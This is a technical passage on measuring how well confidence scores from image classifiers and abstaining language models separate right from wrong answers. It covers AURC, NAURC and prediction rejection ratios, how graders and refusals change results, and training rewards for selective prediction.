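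The new scores gave a worthwhile gain for 58 of the 84 networks, and Cattelan and Silva kept the softmax response for the rest. After this tuning, AURC and the coverage available at a fixed target accuracy both had a rank correlation with accuracy very close to 1. So, at least for these classifiers, the apparent trade-off between accuracy and the quality of confidence estimates came mostly from poor default scores.

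This result does not mean that accuracy alone can settle a comparison between two similar models. The 84 networks include some as old as AlexNet, from 2012, and across such a wide range, a rank correlation can be nearly perfect even if a few models with similar accuracy are in the wrong order. AURC also depends partly on accuracy, so some correlation is inevitable. But the result shows that a comparison of untuned models is partly a comparison of their default scores. Retuning requires little data, since fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to get close to the best value of p on ImageNet.

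### Why NAURC falls as accuracy rises

Tuning brought the 84 networks' NAURC values much closer together, but the more accurate networks still had lower values. Cattelan and Silva interpret this to mean that more accurate classifiers are also better at predicting their own failures. The pattern could also be due to a defect in NAURC, whose intermediate values depend somewhat on accuracy.

The size of the defect is easy to calculate for a score whose failure AUROC stays constant as accuracy changes. Suppose that any threshold that accepts a share t of the correct answers accepts a share t⁶ of the wrong ones. The failure AUROC is then 0.857, close to the median of 0.85 in the study of 523 classifiers, but NAURC falls from 0.181 at 70% accuracy to 0.173 at 85%. VGG16 and EfficientNet-V2-XL have roughly these accuracies, and their best NAURCs differ by 0.015, so the formula alone could explain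 about half of that difference.

The defect matters more when accuracy falls sharply. Cattelan and Silva also tested some of the networks on corrupted images, where the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 81% to 27% at the strongest corruption level. NAURC rose as accuracy fell, following the same trend as on clean images. For the score with a constant failure AUROC, a similar fall in accuracy would raise NAURC from about 0.175 to about 0.22, even though the score would be no worse at separating right from wrong answers.

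Larger differences in NAURC need another explanation, which can lie in the models themselves. The model in the earlier example always answers the easy half of the questions correctly and gets 40% of the hard half right, with nothing to show in advance which of those answers are wrong. Its accuracy can rise from 70% to 85% either because more questions become easy or because it does better on the hard ones.

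| Model, with the best possible score | Base accuracy | Failure AUROC | NAURC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of questions easy, 40% right on the rest | 0.70 | 0.857 | 0.17 | 0.092 |
| 75% of questions easy, 40% right on the rest | 0.85 | 0.941 | 0.06 | 0.021 |
| 50% of questions easy, 70% right on the rest | 0.85 | 0.794 | 0.25 | 0.046 |

NAURC improves considerably if more questions become easy, but it gets worse, as does failure AUROC, if the model does better on the hard questions. Both changes are about ten times as large as the 0.008 that comes from the formula. The tuned ImageNet classifiers look more like the first case, with a better network becoming certain about more images.

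Both explanations probably contribute to the link between NAURC and accuracy, and the formula's share is largest where the differences are small. Plotting failure AUROC against accuracy for the tuned scores would help separate the two, because failure AUROC has no such drift. Cattelan and Silva also publish AUROC results, so this needs no new experiments.

Unpredictable errors limit failure AUROC just as they limit NAURC. Each model in the table has the best confidence score it could have, yet their failure AUROCs range from 0.79 to 0.94. Comparing the first and last rows by failure AUROC would suggest that the 70% accurate model has the better confidence score, although neither model's score can be improved.

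### Where the gap to the ideal curve comes from

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, try to separate these causes. They develop the account, also found in Rabanser's thesis, of the gap between a system's curve and the ideal one. (E-AURC is the average of this gap over all coverages.) They name five sources:

- **Bayes noise** is the average chance that even the best possible classifier would get an accepted question wrong.
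- **Approximation error** is meant to measure how far the model falls short of that best classifier on the accepted questions.
- **Ranking error** compares the accepted questions with the same number of questions on which the model is most likely to be right. It is the difference between the model's average chances of being right on the two sets.
- **Statistical noise** comes from the finite test set. For n test questions it is at most C√(ln(1/δ)/n), where C is a constant and δ is the probability that the bound fails.
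- **Practical slack** covers imperfect training and differences between the training data and the data in use.

They claim that the gap at any coverage is at most the sum of these terms, but the version they print for two classes has a mistake. They define approximation error as the average of |η_h − η|, where η_h is the probability that the model's answer is right and η is the probability that the true class is class 1. These probabilities are equal for a model that always answers "class 1", so its approximation error is zero even on questions where class 1 is never right.

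A small example shows that the bound then fails. Suppose the true class is never class 1 on half of the questions and is class 1 with probability 0.9 on the other half. A model that always answers "class 1" has a base accuracy of 0.45. If it ranks the half where class 1 is never correct first, its selective accuracy at coverage 0.45 is 0. The ideal ordering would achieve 1, so the gap is 1. Bayes noise and approximation error are both 0 at that coverage and ranking error is 0.9, so the three terms sum to less than the gap.

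The bound holds if we define approximation error as the best classifier's chance of being right minus the model's chance. Bayes noise and this approximation error then add up to the selective risk, which the gap can never exceed, so the bound would hold even without the ranking term. The terms are better read as possible causes of the gap than as shares that add up to it. Rabanser and Papernot say that the terms interact and that it is hard to attribute the gap uniquely to any of them.

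Their experiments vary one cause at a time. On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, they increased the overlap between the classes and compared models from logistic regression to a small neural network. On CIFAR-100 and a collection of car photographs, they compared a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. They also separately examined the CIFAR images on which human labellers disagreed most. The accuracy curves were further from the ideal for weaker models, noisier labels, corrupted images, and tissue slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data.

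These results are plausible, but E-AURC is a poor measure for them. Weaker models, noisier labels and corrupted images all reduce accuracy, and E-AURC usually grows as accuracy falls even if the failure AUROC stays the same. The increases in E-AURC therefore do not show how much worse the ranking became. Reporting failure AUROC as well would have helped.

Rabanser and Papernot's test of temperature scaling is cleaner, because temperature scaling leaves the answers unchanged. On CIFAR-100, it made the stated probabilities more accurate but barely changed E-AURC. Ensembles of five networks reduced E-AURC most, though an ensemble also changes the answers. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that temperature scaling is inherently limited in how much it can improve ranking, reasoning that two questions swap places in the confidence ranking only at isolated temperatures.

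That conclusion is too strong. Each pair of questions may change order at a different temperature, so moving far from a temperature of 1 can reorder a great many pairs. Choosing the temperature by AURC more than halved NAURC for EfficientNet-V2-XL. The CIFAR-100 networks were probably more like VGG16, for which the softmax response was already about as good as any alternative.

Ranking error is the most useful idea in this work for judging a confidence score. It compares the score with the best ordering possible in advance, not with the ideal ordering. All three models in the table of easy and hard questions have a ranking error of zero. In practice, evaluators cannot calculate ranking error directly because they don't know the true probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict where the first one is wrong, which requires only labelled data. If the second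 model predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the score can still improve. Otherwise, the score may be close to its limit, or the second model may be too weak.

### A procedure for comparing scores and systems

To compare confidence scores, hold the answers fixed:

1. Run one model on the test set and compute every score for the same answers.
2. Tune every score that has adjustable settings on the same held-out data, including the temperature of the softmax response.
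3. Report AURC if the most confident answers matter most, or failure AUROC if all wrongly ordered pairs matter equally. With fixed answers, E-AURC and NAURC rank the scores as AURC does, and AUGRC ranks them as failure AUROC does.

If a method retrains the network, the answers cannot stay fixed, and a single comparison with the old system mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the method's score. The evaluator can separate them by also testing the retrained network with the softmax response. Comparing that result with the original network's softmax result shows the effect of the training, while comparing it with the retrained network's result under the method's own score shows the effect of the score. The extra test is worth doing because, according to a 2023 finding by Feng and colleagues cited by Cattelan and Silva, the retrained network did better with the ordinary softmax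 response than with the score designed for it for some of the leading methods of this kind.

To compare complete systems, use the same questions for both and report four things:

1. **Base accuracy.** This gives the right-hand end of each curve and is necessary for interpreting the other numbers.
2. **Both risk–coverage curves in one plot, with the coverages at which they cross.** The less accurate system is worse at full coverage, so it can be the better choice only to the left of a crossing. If the curves do not cross, the more accurate system is at least as good at every coverage. Plots of generalized risk cross at the same coverages, because both curves are multiplied by the same number. A crossing near the left edge may depend on one or two errors, so the evaluator should check how often it appears in bootstrap resamples.
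3. **One joint measure.** AUGRC suits an operator with a fixed number of questions to process, and AURC suits one who needs a fixed number of accepted answers. If users will read the scores as probabilities, ECUAS is more suitable than either.
4. **Failure AUROC.** It helps to explain the joint measure, by showing whether a system's advantage comes from better ranking or only from fewer errors.

An operator who knows the required coverage or risk should compare the models' curves at that point and give the areas less weight. If a model has a low failure AUROC, the operator should try a better score on it before rejecting it. With its default score, EfficientNet-V2-XL would have failed any application that required an error rate of 2%, although with a better score the same network could meet that requirement on more than half of the images.

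## Applying the measures to language models that may abstain

An image classifier gives a class and a confidence score for every picture, and a program can check the class against a label. A language model writes free text, which someone has to grade and which has no obvious confidence score. The model may also decline a question before anyone has set a threshold. Before drawing a risk–coverage curve, an evaluator has to decide how to grade answers, measure confidence, and treat refusals, and these choices can change which system looks best.

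### Grading free-form answers

Many automatic graders compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence and the fraction of the reference's words in it. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because the fractions are 1/6 and 1. Several studies require a score of 0.5, so they would mark the longer answer wrong.

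This grader is biased toward short answers, and so are some confidence scores. One such score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or parts of words that the model produces one at a time. Each token's probability is below 1, so long answers tend to get low scores. A grader with the same bias makes such a score look better than it is.

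In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven graders, on four models and four datasets, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Answer length, used alone as a confidence score, did well under graders based on word overlap or text similarity but came last when another language model did the grading. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using language-model graders after checking them against human grades on the task at hand.

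In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues examined how much a favorable grader can help a method. They counted how often each of 14 methods ranked in the top three, first with an average over several language-model judges and then with the grader that suited the method best. The method that scores an answer by its lowest token probability ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases with the average and in 50% with the best grader. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

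One recommendation is to compute the measure separately for each of several judges and average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the measured area could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the judges make, such as trusting a wrong reference answer. Evaluators can avoid the problem where a program can check answers exactly, as with code or numerical mathematics.

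### Where the confidence score comes from

The most common confidence scores use token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, or a confidence percentage that the model generates. Token probabilities require almost no extra computation if the developer makes them available. Agreement requires several answers to each question. Semantic entropy refines this approach by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups.

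The best source depends on the questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports E-AURC for several scores, including these two for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model:

| E-AURC, Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer text | 0.194 | 0.244 | 0.225 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.045 | 0.163 | 0.210 |

If both scores apply to the same answers, differences within a column come entirely from how the scores rank those answers. In that case, semantic entropy is far better on trivia but hardly worth the extra computation on the medical questions. Differences between columns are harder to interpret because E-AURC also changes with accuracy. A random ordering's E-AURC is at most 0.368, so an E-AURC of 0.194 corresponds to an NAURC of at least 0.53. The exact value depends on the base accuracy.

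Stated percentages are popular because they work with any model that can follow instructions, but they are often far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got 16% to 29% of the questions right on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice exam questions. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so this overconfidence alone would not affect it. The more serious problem is that many answers get the same score.

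According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a simple prompt, whether or not they are right. If a model with 70% accuracy gives the same top score to 90% of its answers, the best case for its ranking is that the remaining 10% are all wrong. Expected selective risk is then flat at 0.22 up to coverage 0.9, AURC is about 0.226 compared with 0.050 for the ideal ordering, and NAURC is about 0.70. The paper also reports that simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations reached a failure AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance, so the models contained information about their errors that their stated confidence did not convey.

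The prompt can also limit the number of thresholds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks for one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", so a curve based on these classes has at most ten distinct thresholds. Even when a model can choose any number, it may use only a few. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) identifies this as one source of error when models translate between numbers and words for probability. The rule for tied blocks is essential when scores are coarse, because file order could otherwise decide most of the ranking.

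Stated confidence may work better in larger models. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), it changed with the wording of the request, but less so for larger models. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.751 for the stated confidence of a Gemini model on medical exam questions. Stated confidence also tended to separate right from wrong answers better where the model was more accurate, though the correlation comes from only six model–dataset pairs and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). An evaluator who uses stated confidence should fix the wording of the request in advance and report how many distinct values the model gave.

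### A refusal gives one operating point

Suppose the model behind ordering P responds "I don't know" to the last two of its ten questions. It answers the other eight, two of them wrongly, so its coverage is 0.8 and its selective risk is 0.25. This single operating point doesn't show what the risk would be at a coverage of 0.6 or 1.0, so a paper that reports only a refusal rate and an error rate doesn't give enough information to compute an AURC.

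One risk–coverage point is enough for some comparisons. An evaluator can compare the model's risk with another system's at coverage 0.8, or assign penalties to refusals and wrong answers. If the penalty is 0.3 for a refusal and 1 for a wrong answer, the model's average penalty per question is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.26. With a threshold that accepts only the first seven answers, it would be 0.19.

Changing the prompt can produce more points, for example by asking the model to answer only if it is 90% sure. But a new prompt may change the answers as well as the refusals, so points from different prompts need not lie on any one system's curve. A confidence score for each answer avoids this problem, but it gives a curve only up to coverage 0.8. To extend the curve further, the evaluator has to decide how to treat the refusals.

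### Forcing an answer, ranking refusals last or stopping the curve

When a model abstains, the evaluator can ask it again and require an answer. Luo, Wu and colleagues do something similar in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* when an output lacks an answer in the expected format. They append a sentence saying the thinking time has ended, and the model continues with its final answer. They obtain missing confidence scores in the same way. Forcing answers gives every model a curve up to full coverage and makes the models' base accuracies comparable.

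If P's forced answers to the last two questions are the original ones (correct at rank 9, wrong at rank 10), AURC is still 0.153. The table shows this value alongside the alternatives.

| Treatment of the two refusals | AURC |
|---|---|
| Stop at coverage 0.8 and divide the sum of the eight risks by ten | 0.101 |
| Stop at coverage 0.8 and divide the sum by eight | 0.126 |
| Force answers and use their own scores | 0.153 |
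| Force answers but tie them in last place | 0.159 |
| Rank the refusals last and count them as errors | 0.174 |

The last option needs no second prompt and gives a worst case. If the forced answers ranked last, AURC would lie between 0.143 (both right) and 0.174 (both wrong). But this option treats a refusal as no better than a wrong answer at full coverage, which defeats part of the purpose of letting a model abstain.

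Refusals should also have their own category in the grading. Luo and colleagues' judge, for instance, can reply only "YES" or "NO" when asked whether an answer is correct, so an unforced refusal would presumably count as wrong. A refusal is often a stock phrase, and the model may give its tokens a high probability. A score based on token probabilities could then rank it at the top as a confident error. If this happened with both of P's refusals, AURC would be 0.560.

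Stopping the curve describes what users see, because nobody forces the model to answer in normal use. But dividing the sum of the selective risks by all ten questions gives an unscaled area, which makes refusing look better than it is. The table shows what happens if P's model withholds more and more of its least confident answers.

| Questions answered | Unscaled area | Rescaled to the range covered | Forced answers |
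|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| 8 | 0.101 | 0.126 | 0.153 |
| 6 | 0.062 | 0.103 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.153 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.153 |

The ordering is the same in every row, and the model has not become better at recognizing its errors. The unscaled area falls because each further refusal removes a positive term from the sum, so a model that refused every question would get zero, the best possible score.

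Rescaling removes this automatic reward, but the rescaled area still averages risk over a different range of coverage for each model. P's rescaled area falls because its risk is lower on the left of the curve. Ordering Q has errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, so its risk is higher on the left. If Q's model refuses its last two questions, it avoids two errors, yet its rescaled area rises from 0.324 to 0.340. Two models with different refusal rates should therefore be compared over the coverages that both reach.

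Forcing answers is the best choice for comparing confidence scores. To judge a finished product, the evaluator should also plot the model's own operating point, which may not lie on the forced curve. Suppose P's model refuses the questions at ranks 4 and 8 instead of the last two. Its forced answers to both are wrong, so refusing them gives a selective risk of 0.125 at coverage 0.8, compared with 0.25 on the forced curve. The refusals therefore contain information about errors that the confidence score lacks, and an evaluation based only on the forced curve would miss it.

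### The accuracy–rejection area and the prediction rejection ratio

Work on language models often uses measures in which higher is better. The area under the accuracy–rejection curve, or AUARC, is the accuracy of the accepted answers, averaged over rejection rates. If each answer is either right or wrong and both measures average over the same points, AUARC equals 1 − AURC, so it is also based on selective risk. For ordering P, AUARC is 0.847.

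The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) puts this area on a scale from a random to an ideal ordering:

PRR = (AUARC − random area)/(ideal area − random area).

An ideal ordering has a PRR of 1, a random one has an expected PRR of 0, and a negative value means worse than random. If r is the base error rate, substituting 1 − AURC for each area gives

PRR = (r − AURC)/(r − ideal AURC) = 1 − NAURC.

For ordering P, this is 0.624. The relation also holds for graded answers if the loss is one minus the quality. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) describes the ability to handle graded answers as an advantage over AUROC, since translations and summaries are rarely entirely right or entirely wrong.

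PRR could equally well use generalized risk, so the name alone does not identify the quantity a paper reports. With generalized risk, PRR would be one minus the scaled AUGRC. For right-or-wrong answers, this equals 2A − 1, where A is the failure AUROC. Ordering P would then score 0.524 instead of 0.624.

Recent definitions use selective risk. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) plots the average quality of the outputs whose uncertainty is below a threshold. The formula in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), on programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, also divides by the number of outputs that remain. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* likewise averages the quality of the retained answers. However, the function labels its result "prr" although it returns the area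 without comparing it with the random and ideal areas. For P it returns 0.847, which a user could mistake for the ratio.

Older results may use a different kind of risk. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) used PRR for translation and speech recognition and credited the idea to work by Malinin and others from 2017 and 2019. It defines PRR as a ratio of two areas, which works with either selective or generalized risk, and Malinin and Gales were plotting generalized risk around that time. A flat random curve in a paper's plot means the paper used selective risk, while a straight line that falls to zero when the system rejects everything means it used generalized risk.

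Many papers also leave out the left end of the curve. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies when an AI agent should pass a decision to a larger model, stops at 50% rejection because excessive rejection "artificially inflates quality measures". *Efficient Hallucination Detection* stops at the same point because rejecting more than half of the outputs is usually impractical. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) allows up to 75% rejection. Such limits can reverse the result of a comparison, as orderings P and Q show.

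| Version of PRR | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk, no rejection limit | 0.62 | −0.10 |
| Selective risk, up to 75% rejected | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Selective risk, up to 50% rejected | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Generalized risk, no rejection limit | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The values with limits follow LM-Polygraph's code, which for ten answers and a 50% limit averages over coverages 0.6 to 1.0. The six most confident answers are accepted at all five coverages, so an error at rank 1 counts the same as one at rank 6. On a large test set, the order within the more confident half does not affect PRR with a 50% limit. The measure therefore suits an operator who will always accept at least half of the answers, but it leaves out the part of the curve that matters to one who accepts only the safest few.

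Without a limit, PRR has the same strengths and weaknesses as NAURC, so it is suitable for comparing confidence scores on the same answers but not for choosing between models.

### AURC as a training reward

Since AURC is a sum of rank weights, it can also serve as a training objective. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, presented at ICML 2026, introduces a method of this kind called RLSR, for "reinforcement learning for selection reward". The model writes a chain of reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and training strengthens the outputs that earn higher rewards. Each training step has four parts:

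1. The model writes 32 outputs for each of 48 questions.
2. The program pools all 1,536 outputs and sorts them by stated confidence.
3. Each output gets the weight that an error at its rank would have in AURC before division by N, which is 1/t + … + 1/N at rank t. The reward is this weight if the answer is right and minus this weight if it is wrong.
4. The program compares each reward with the average for the same question and adjusts the model toward outputs that did better.

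The weight is about 7.9 for the most confident output and 0.0007 for the least confident. Because the weights average 1, the mean reward over the pool is 1 − 2 × AURC, so a higher mean reward always means a lower AURC. Luo and colleagues could have used only the penalties for wrong answers, which have the same optimum, but then a right answer would receive no reward, however confident the model was.

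The reward has a weakness that is not visible in the average, because the algorithm credits each output only with its own reward and not with its effect on the ranks of the others. Any answer that is more likely right than wrong has a higher expected reward at a higher rank. The reward therefore pushes both an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 90% chance toward the top, whereas AURC improves only if the answers more likely to be right end up higher.

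Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models that were already old by 2026. They compared RLSR with the untrained model and with two existing methods, RLVR and RLCR. RLVR rewards only correctness, while RLCR also subtracts a Brier penalty, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. One training set was HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, modified so that some of those paragraphs were missing. The other was BigMath, a collection of mathematical problems. The table gives the average AURC for Qwen2.5-7B on tests similar to the training data and on other tests.

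| AURC, Qwen2.5-7B | HotPotQA training, similar tests | HotPotQA training, other tests | BigMath training, similar tests | BigMath training, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

RLSR has the lowest average in every column, and also for Llama-3.1-8B trained on HotPotQA (0.41 against 0.43 for RLCR on similar tests). Its largest gain was in the first column, but its lead over RLVR there halved when the tests were repeated with some randomness in the choice of words. RLSR still had a clear lead, with an average AURC over five random seeds of 0.478, against 0.509 for RLCR and 0.537 for RLVR. Results on single datasets also vary. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the untrained model had a lower AURC than the version that RLSR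 trained on HotPotQA (0.55 against 0.58).

Grading affects the size of the gain too. Luo and colleagues used a Llama-3.1-8B model as judge for the main results on four of the other test sets, and regraded the same answers with two more judges.

| AURC by judge | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| RLSR | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

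The training methods rank in the same order under all three judges, but RLSR's lead over RLVR shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02. Changing the judge affects AURC more than changing the training method does, so AURCs from papers that use different judges are not comparable.

### How much of the gain is ranking

The RLVR results help separate the effects of accuracy and ranking on AURC, because RLVR trains only accuracy. On the BigMath tests, the untrained model got 59% of its most confident tenth of answers right and 58% of its most confident half. After RLVR, both figures were about 72%. The confidence score was nearly useless for ranking answers before and after training, so almost all of the fall in AURC from 0.41 to 0.28 came from accuracy. RLSR lowered AURC by a further 0.04. Training for accuracy alone therefore achieved about three quarters of the total improvement on mathematics.

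HotPotQA shows the opposite pattern. RLVR lowered AURC by only 0.04, and RLSR by 0.16. According to Luo and colleagues, RLSR's risk at full coverage was typically similar to or slightly higher than that of the other trained models, so its extra gain must come mainly from ranking. The results on the modified HotPotQA questions alone support this. RLVR's stated confidence was near 1 on almost every question, so its calibration error of 0.62 implies an accuracy of about 37%. Its AURC of 0.63 is what a useless score would give at that accuracy. To reach RLSR's 0.44 with a useless score, a model would need an accuracy of 56%. If RLSR's accuracy was also about 37%, its NAURC was about 0.48.

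Luo and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy between the three trained models by looking only at questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. The average stated confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones by 0.02 with RLVR, 0.06 with RLCR and 0.37 with RLSR. Restricting the questions this way is a good control, but the difference in average confidence depends on the numerical scale of the scores, which AURC ignores, so failure AUROC on the same questions would have been a better test.

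A more important question is whether the training improved the model's ability to recognize its own errors or improved only its stated confidence. Luo and colleagues repeated the HotPotQA experiment with other confidence scores, retraining RLCR and RLSR for each score.

| AURC, similar tests | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
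| Agreement among eight answers | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

With agreement as the score, RLSR's lead over RLVR falls from 0.12 to 0.02. The RLVR model, which had no training in confidence, does better with agreement than RLSR does with stated confidence. This resembles the case of EfficientNet-V2-XL, where most of the apparent weakness came from the default score. RLSR's main benefit is probably that it makes stated confidence a useful score, since stated confidence needs only one output per question, while agreement needs eight.

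The result at a single operating point is weaker than one would expect from the areas. Luo and colleagues also tested the HotPotQA-trained models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. They chose thresholds on 1,272 questions and applied them to 1,273 others. RLVR could not reach the target at any threshold. Temperature scaling did not help, because rescaling a single stated confidence per answer cannot change how the answers are ranked. RLCR achieved 72.2% accuracy on the test questions and RLSR 78.9%, and Luo and colleagues conclude that only RLSR meets the target with reasonable coverage.

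Coverage was only 1.4% for RLCR and 3.0% for RLSR. The percentages imply that RLCR got 13 of 18 answers right and RLSR got 30 of 38. RLSR met the 75% accuracy target, and RLCR would have met it if one more of its 18 answers had been right. The 95% Wilson interval for RLSR's accuracy runs from about 64% to 89%, so this test does not establish that its true accuracy is above 75%.

*SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in 2025 as *Calibrating LLMs for Selective Prediction*, builds selective prediction into ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It optimizes performance on the questions that the model covers, with the stated aim of better balancing coverage and usefulness. Mao and colleagues claim significantly better abstention than standard baselines, with high accuracy, on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and MedConceptsQA. Because such an objective can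 improve through better answers as well as better ranking, the fine-tuned model should also be run with an ordinary confidence score, like any other retrained network.

### When the order of models depends on the measure

Which of the four versions of Qwen2.5-7B is best depends on the measure. After HotPotQA training, RLSR has the best AURC on similar tests, but RLCR has by far the lowest calibration error (0.05 against 0.24), and RLSR has no clear advantage in base accuracy over the other two trained versions. A buyer who reads the stated confidence as a probability would therefore choose RLCR, while one who only sets a threshold on it would choose RLSR. ECUAS, which gave mixed results for stated confidence in the TriviaQA tests, would suit the first buyer better than AURC.

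Models with the same AURC can also differ in accuracy at a given coverage. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematical problems, the RLVR and RLSR versions trained on BigMath both have an AURC of 0.36. RLVR is right on 36 of its 50 most confident answers and RLSR on 34, a gap that could easily be chance. At half coverage, RLVR is right on 154 of 250 answers and RLSR on 165, so an operator who plans to accept half of the answers would probably do better with RLSR.

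For text classifiers, too, the ranking of methods can depend on the measure. When Hashimoto and colleagues applied their film-review classifiers to restaurant reviews, label smoothing had the highest failure AUROC, at 0.983, while kNN-UE, their own method, had the lowest E-AURC. Multiplied by 1,000, the E-AURCs were 12.90 for label smoothing and 9.92 for kNN-UE, but the standard deviation for label smoothing over five training runs was 6.09, which is too large for either ranking to be reliable.
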